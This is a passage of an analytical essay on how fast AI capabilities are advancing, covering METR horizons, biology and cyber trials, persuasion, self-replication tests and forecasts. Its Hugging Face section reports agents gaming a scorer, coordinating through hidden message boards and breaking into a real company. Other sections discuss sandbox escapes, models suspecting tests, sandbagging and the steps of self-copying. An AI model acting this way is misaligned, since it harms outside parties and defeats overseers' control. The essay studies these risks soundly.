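That makes her about one and a half times as fast as working alone, even though the agent fails more than half the time. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to 187 minutes and the agent slows her down. Poor work that looks finished therefore wastes a lot of time, and OpenAI's researchers say they get some of it. In earlier METR studies, including a trial with software developers, people working with AI sometimes did worse than people working alone.

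By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision. METR's interviewees likewise said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

The two bodies of evidence do conflict over how much we can infer about real work from the index. If the index rises at 1.9 times its usual pace of 14 points a year, the rule of thumb about index points implies that horizons double about every two months. Nothing in OpenAI's task data comes close to that. METR accepts that its index favours easily checked work and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also gives an example where scores understate the improvement. Mathematics scores haven't risen much faster than before, although AI has begun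 to help solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades.

On the checklist, the evidence for faster AI research is stronger than the evidence for agents running long projects without direction. Agents that finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own are a long way from running a project for months. But the indirect route doesn't require this ability at first, because people can use unreliable agents to build better ones. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident in this view, which changed several times during the study.

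An experiment could measure the effect directly by comparing the same researchers with and without AI. METR says this would be extremely informative but hard to organise. Volunteers might also be hard to find at OpenAI, where the typical respondent to a staff survey said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months.

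## Testing for dangerous capabilities directly

A model can score well on programming or speed up AI research and still be no help to someone making a weapon, so researchers test the dangerous abilities themselves, usually with harmless stand-ins. We can interpret a pass only if we know how much more a real disaster would require, and a fail only if we know how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

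### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

AI models do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But good answers may be useless to someone who can't put them into practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best chatbots of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

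Four people (5.2%) with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the rate with AI could be from under 2% to about 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI more than doubles a beginner's chances.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

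Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Even if every participant had succeeded, they would still have been far from carrying out a biological attack, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The low success rates are decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating those rates as a worst case, since people with more skill or better tools might get much more help from the same models.

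### Was the problem the hands or the advice?

One common explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up only through practice. If so, better chatbots might not help beginners much.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different explanation for part of the failure. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, read the chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step as having requested the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 ended up with a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

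So 31 people chose badly on paper and 17 failed at the laboratory bench. If all 60 had succeeded at the 41% rate of those who chose well, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose badly might have failed later anyway. But they also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find that AI helps more. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat.

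Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Both could be right about different parts of the pathway. Guerra adds that the risk is really hard to test from end to end, so all the evidence comes from parts of it.

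### Newer biology results

AI helps beginners much more when the work is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that AI multiplied the odds of a non-expert writing a workable laboratory plan by 4.7.

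AISI also reports that beginners in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with the help of AI, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link on one task and didn't find it. AISI gives few details of its internal studies, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

Automation could reduce the need for people with laboratory skills. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or beat experts at tasks that combine biology and software, and an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. In November researchers in Shanghai described a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built and stocked the laboratory and sometimes had to fix the machines, and that the work doesn't show that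 beginners could do anything dangerous there.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires a model to substitute for a leading specialist, not just help a beginner. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's November assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Teams used the model for up to 16 hours on stand-in scenarios, including one with viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new or important.

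Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so the feasibility scores may understate what it could do with better tools. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted the company to explain what result would have crossed the threshold. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it.

Even if a model did cross it, causing harm would still take people with the intent, materials and skill to use the model's help. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Anthropic can do this because Claude runs on computers the company controls. People download open-weight models and run them themselves, so the developer can't block anyone from using them. Guerra's team found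 that these models had abilities comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. For now, the biological danger comes from what people might do with AI's help.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

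Tests of hacking are more realistic, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

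Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, but a later version of the model soon succeeded. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

If all 32 steps are equally hard and independent of one another, a 30% chance of finishing implies this success rate per step:

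0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96%

A 60% chance of completing the attack implies a success rate of about 98% per step. An improvement of two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the chance of completing the attack.

An attacker who can try ten times, with a 30% chance each time, will succeed at least once with probability:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six could partly be luck. Some of the later steps were also probably harder than the early ones. With a 96% chance of success at every step, a failed attempt would complete about 12 steps on average, but the seven failed attempts by Mythos Preview averaged nearly 18.

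### What a real defender would change

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first.

Suppose a defender has a 5% chance of noticing the attacker at each step and shutting it out. The attacker gets through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95^32), which cuts the 30% chance of finishing to about 6%. The steps are also no longer independent, because careless work at step five can alert the defender, who then blocks every later step.

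The attempts aren't independent either. A company that has caught one intruder can change its passwords, fix the weakness and watch for the same methods, so the tenth attempt is harder than the first. The 97% figure is more realistic for an attacker who tries ten poorly protected companies that don't warn one another.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least take over small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A failure in these tests would be only modest evidence of safety, because scores kept rising up to the spending limit AISI had set, and an attacker with more money might get further.

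AISI's shorter hacking tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had limited the model's computing power.

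Defenders benefit from better models too. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says the model found flaws in the Firefox browser at roughly twice the rate of the previous version. He adds that each round of repairs has left fewer flaws to find.

Taking over one company's network is a serious crime, but it wouldn't end civilisation. To cause a global disaster, attackers would have to disable power, food distribution and payments across many countries with different systems, and keep them down despite engineers' efforts to restore them. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra concerns well-protected systems, so it means an attack of that kind is nearer, but not that Astra could keep a country's systems down for months.

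### Persuading people to change their minds and give money

A machine that needed human helpers would have to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

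| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 points |
| AI | 12.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and the best could win £1,000. Many of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

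The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It sent nearly 300 words at once, while a debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. A test that slowed the AI down would therefore have missed its advantage. Slower conversation, such as speech, might remove some of that advantage, but these experiments used only text.

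In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changes of opinion because the donors gave something up. But giving to a well-known charity is easy and respectable, so the result doesn't show that AI could get someone to help with a dangerous project, or keep up a deception for months while friends and colleagues raised doubts.

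The advantage over people matters most for gradual catastrophes. A 13-point shift in one conversation is small for a conspirator who needs a particular engineer's cooperation, but could be decisive for a campaign that talks to millions of voters.

### Can a model copy itself?

A model that escaped human control would need to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. AISI tests the steps involved separately, using a set of 20 simplified tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, getting computing power and the money for it, installing a copy, and keeping it running.

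In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to do everything in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, a model with a 60% chance at each of the four stages would get through all of them only 13% of the time (0.6^4).

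The tests are more informative when a model fails. AISI argues that a model that can't do one of the parts probably can't copy itself without help, but that it might still fail at the whole process even if it can do every part. These results are more than a year old, so the failures may not apply to current models. Mythos Preview's success at multi-step hacking suggests that newer models would do better at the later stages.

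Even a perfect score on a test of self-copying would be little evidence that an AI could survive without people. Copies on rented computers need electricity, spare parts and someone to pay the bill, and engineers can look for them and shut them down. But copying is an early requirement for lasting loss of control, so rapid improvement at it deserves attention.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a test of hacking ability turned into a real attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents found a shared system where they could leave messages for each other.

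Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got each answer and reject any obtained by cheating.

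About 700 of the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and worked their way further into its systems. The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that finding the answers to the tasks was a lesser aim. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but they joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat.

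The incident is strong evidence of the agents' ability. They broke into a real company that had not agreed to take part, which AISI's simulations can't test. They also coordinated for days, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of this alone. Tests of single agents may therefore underestimate what a group can do.

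Nothing in the investigators' account, however, suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, let alone humanity. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a short summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since most of their deception was aimed at the scorer. They attacked a real company to pass a test. The agents did not meet RAND's first requirement for extinction, which is that an AI has extinction as an objective, but more capable agents with the same habits could do much more damage without that objective.

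The attack also fell far short of a global disaster. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and their activity fell sharply as their runs ended, partly because all the main coordinators' runs had stopped. They had no physical equipment and no lasting independence.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at one week in July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any other removals that were important to their conclusions. Greenblatt notes that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that a breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after that week. The investigation covered neither. An unreleased model did most of the work.

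### When a model suspects a test

A model may fail a test because it can't do the task, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it is *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, but as of 2025 it had not seen one do so unprompted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and might have stronger hidden abilities.

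Testers can also miss an ability through bad luck. A model that succeeds one time in five has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten attempts may not reveal an ability that a patient attacker could use.

Anthropic's latest tests show that a good result can be hard to interpret. The company tested models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment, on tasks that mostly couldn't be solved without breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is very good at finding security flaws, so the decline probably reflects restraint rather than a lack of skill.

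But Mythos 5.2 also suspected aloud that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1% figure is too reassuring. Anthropic accepts that this makes real behaviour harder to predict, and also relies on monitoring during training, records of internal use and outside testers. Models can still misbehave when they know they are being tested, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

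## How well the public and experts have judged the pace

Most people judge how fast AI is moving by intuition, without reading benchmarks or test reports. Intuition tends to go wrong when something grows exponentially or when a machine talks like a person. Experts make some of the same mistakes, and professional AI forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated progress.

### Straight-line guesses about exponential growth

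In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue number series and graphs that grew exponentially. Often, two-thirds of them gave answers less than a tenth of the correct value. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), describe the error as treating exponential growth as closer to linear than it is. They found that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less.

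Suppose an AI can complete one-hour tasks today, and the length of task it can complete doubles every four months. After a year it can complete eight-hour tasks. Someone who expects the same seven-hour gain every year will predict 15 hours after two years and 22 after three. If the doubling continues, the actual figures will be 64 and 512, so the three-year prediction will be too low by a factor of 23.

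In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of things that grow improved people's guesses. But Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020) that people made smaller errors about an epidemic when they read how quickly cases doubled instead of the daily growth rate.

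Charts with a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height, show exponential growth as a straight line that is easy to extend with a ruler, but many people misread them. When Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed people COVID-19 deaths on such a chart, only about 40% correctly answered a basic question about it, compared with more than 80% for an ordinary chart.

None of this research shows whether AI progress will stay exponential. Someone who has just learned about the bias may overcorrect and extrapolate a curve that is about to flatten.

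### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People's abilities tend to go together, so it makes sense not to ask a colleague who can't add two numbers to solve equations. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people apply the same reasoning to AI, treating a failure at something easy for humans, or a success at something hard for humans, as strong evidence of the system's overall ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

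Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers trained a program to predict these revisions. It predicted that people would change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour changed how well people expected the model to do on a difficult chemistry question, while a right answer barely affected their expectations.

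There is some evidence against this account. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five mistakes in ten attempts. Some participants saw mistakes only on the simplest diagrams, and others only on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen the tool fail at easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen it fail at hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

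So a silly mistake may reduce people's willingness to use a tool less than the earlier studies suggest, though it did lower what participants said they expected from AI. The diagrams differed only in complexity, so failures on the easy ones were probably less jarring than those of a chatbot that solves equations and then miscounts the letters in a word.

Fluent speech can mislead people in the other direction. A person who explains a subject clearly usually understands it, which isn't always true of a language model. *Position* (2024) describes how people fall back on what they know about humans when they can't see inside a technology. Anthis and colleagues cite work suggesting that conversation makes people more likely to see a system as humanlike. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and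 twice as confident.

### Does the public underrate AI?

Gottfried and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think too slowly. Four in ten expect it to harm society over the next 20 years. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic, although younger people are more likely to use chatbots.

These answers show that most Americans don't consider AI trivial. But people who answer "too quickly" are objecting to the pace, and their answer doesn't show how fast they think it is. Someone could give that answer because of fake videos and job losses without ever having heard of an AI breaking into a company's network.

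Experiments suggest that people often overrate AI on everyday tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants predicted that AI would save time on 18 of 24 tasks, but expected help from another person to save time on only five. AI actually saved an average of 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and no time on the easy ones. People can also underrate AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* describes experiments in which consumers discounted a computer's advice on tasks that seemed to need human judgement, even where the computer often did better.

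The claim that the public underrates AI is therefore too broad. It is more plausible for abilities that ordinary users never see, especially if their impressions come from free or outdated tools. But none of these studies asked about hacking or AI research, where mistakes would matter most for judging catastrophic risk.

### Developers who felt faster

Experienced professionals can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided, task by task, whether a programmer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

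In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards still believed they had taken 20% less. Economists and machine learning experts read a description of the trial, and their predictions were even less accurate.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The table gives both sets of results in minutes, for a task that would take an hour without AI.

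| | Time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast, 2025 | 46 minutes | |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 48 minutes | |
| Economists' and machine learning experts' forecasts | 37 minutes | |
| Measured, early 2025 | 71 minutes | 61 to 83 minutes |
| Measured in the follow-up, original programmers | 49 minutes | 37 to 65 minutes |
| Measured in the follow-up, new programmers | 58 minutes | 51 to 65 minutes |

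METR's follow-up probably understates how much AI helped. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away others. Some programmers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

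METR described these data as only very weak evidence for the size of the improvement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that newer models materially speed programmers up. The interviews support that conclusion, but both measured intervals include no effect.

The 2025 result applies to early-2025 tools used by people who knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings or later models. People often misuse it as proof that AI doesn't help programmers. The gap between how fast participants felt they worked and their recorded times has wider relevance. It is a good reason to distrust the claim by Anthropic employees that AI made them 12 times as productive, though it doesn't establish the true figure.

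### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

In mid-January 2026, the longest 50% horizon on METR's chart was about five hours. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year, including a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

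Going from five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings. On METR's central estimate of 12 hours, AI had completed 1.3 of them, more than half, about a month into the forecast. Cotra acknowledged that this estimate was very uncertain, but she had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably.

Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. We may never find out whether she was right, since Kinniment and colleagues report that such abilities are getting harder to measure. If Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is roughly correct, her first median was too low and her second guess was too high.

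The kind of task also matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For tasks of the same kind, it predicted a 90% success rate only on those that take people hours or days.

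The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for its first year than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, developments that the scenario fits into 12 months take about 18. They were assessing their own scenario, and their result depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging every prediction separately gave 75% even before the revision.

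The same group had become more cautious by then. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had brought his median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's November report on Anthropic then surprised many forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI). The METR team hadn't expected a large acceleration either. The AI Futures Project now thinks reality is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this one measure, although Naam judges that agents working alone are far behind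 it.

### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project published its latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The update forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A company could pass this point and still employ people, because people and AI together might do better than either alone. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

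In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate prediction records). Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, runs questions on two versions of general AI. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

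| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, with no robotics | August 2028 |
| | General AI, which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
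| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The forecast dates differ partly because the milestones are defined differently. A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't have to do physical tasks, while one of the Metaculus questions includes a physical test. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone is much like the Forecasting Research Institute's, and their dates are still more than 20 years apart. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

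Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, yet the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the automation of every occupation 69 years after the automation of every task. Answers that change this much with the wording probably don't come from a detailed picture of the future. The researchers' date for the automation of every task was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

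The Forecasting Research Institute's dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the other 20% would make the date by which arrival is 50% likely later than 2050. But the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. All the forecasts in the table except the AI Futures Project's also came before METR's November report.

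That report is the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its mind. The group takes it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model.

A surprise like this could mean that either the model or the new estimate is wrong. If METR were four times as likely to report such a speed-up when it is real as when it isn't, the report would raise the chance that the speed-up is real from 4% to only about 14%. Accepting METR's figure means believing that the report is far stronger evidence than that or that the 4% was badly mistaken. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model was wrong and looked for the fault. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had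 several plausible interpretations.

Small changes in the figure also move the dates a lot. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) proposed tracking how quickly the extra speed AI gives programmers is doubling. The same idea works roughly for overall progress. If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, the extra speed rose from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months.

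If AI caused 80% of the total speed-up, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times becomes 1.24 to 2.6 times for AI alone. With that range and the same figure for May, the doubling time could be from two months to nearly two years.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had expected a finding like METR's, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, but that nobody should treat the possibility as negligible. Given the forecasters' records, that position seems easier to defend than confidence in any particular year. Even a superhuman AI researcher would directly supply only the seventh item on the checklist.

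### Checking your own judgement

Cotra could discover her mistake within weeks because she had written down a number, a date and a range. Anyone can do the same by choosing a task that AI can't yet do, deciding what would count as success, and giving a probability that AI will succeed within a year. The forecast's score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if AI succeeds, 0 if not), so lower is better. If AI succeeds, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. One forecast reveals very little, but twenty will start to show whether a person tends to expect too much or too little.

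It's safer to judge growth by counting doublings than by guessing, and a conclusion that holds only at the fastest plausible doubling time deserves less confidence.

Office workers can run a small version of METR's trial on themselves. They can list twenty similar tasks, toss a coin before each to decide whether to use AI, and time them all, including any checking. This will measure how one tool affects one person's speed, which the programmers in METR's trial couldn't judge by feel, but it won't reveal much about frontier models.

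When several forecasts change in the same week, it's worth checking whether they rest on the same evidence. Many of the forecasts that changed in November 2026 changed because of one METR report, so someone who treated each revision as a separate reason for alarm would have counted that report several times.
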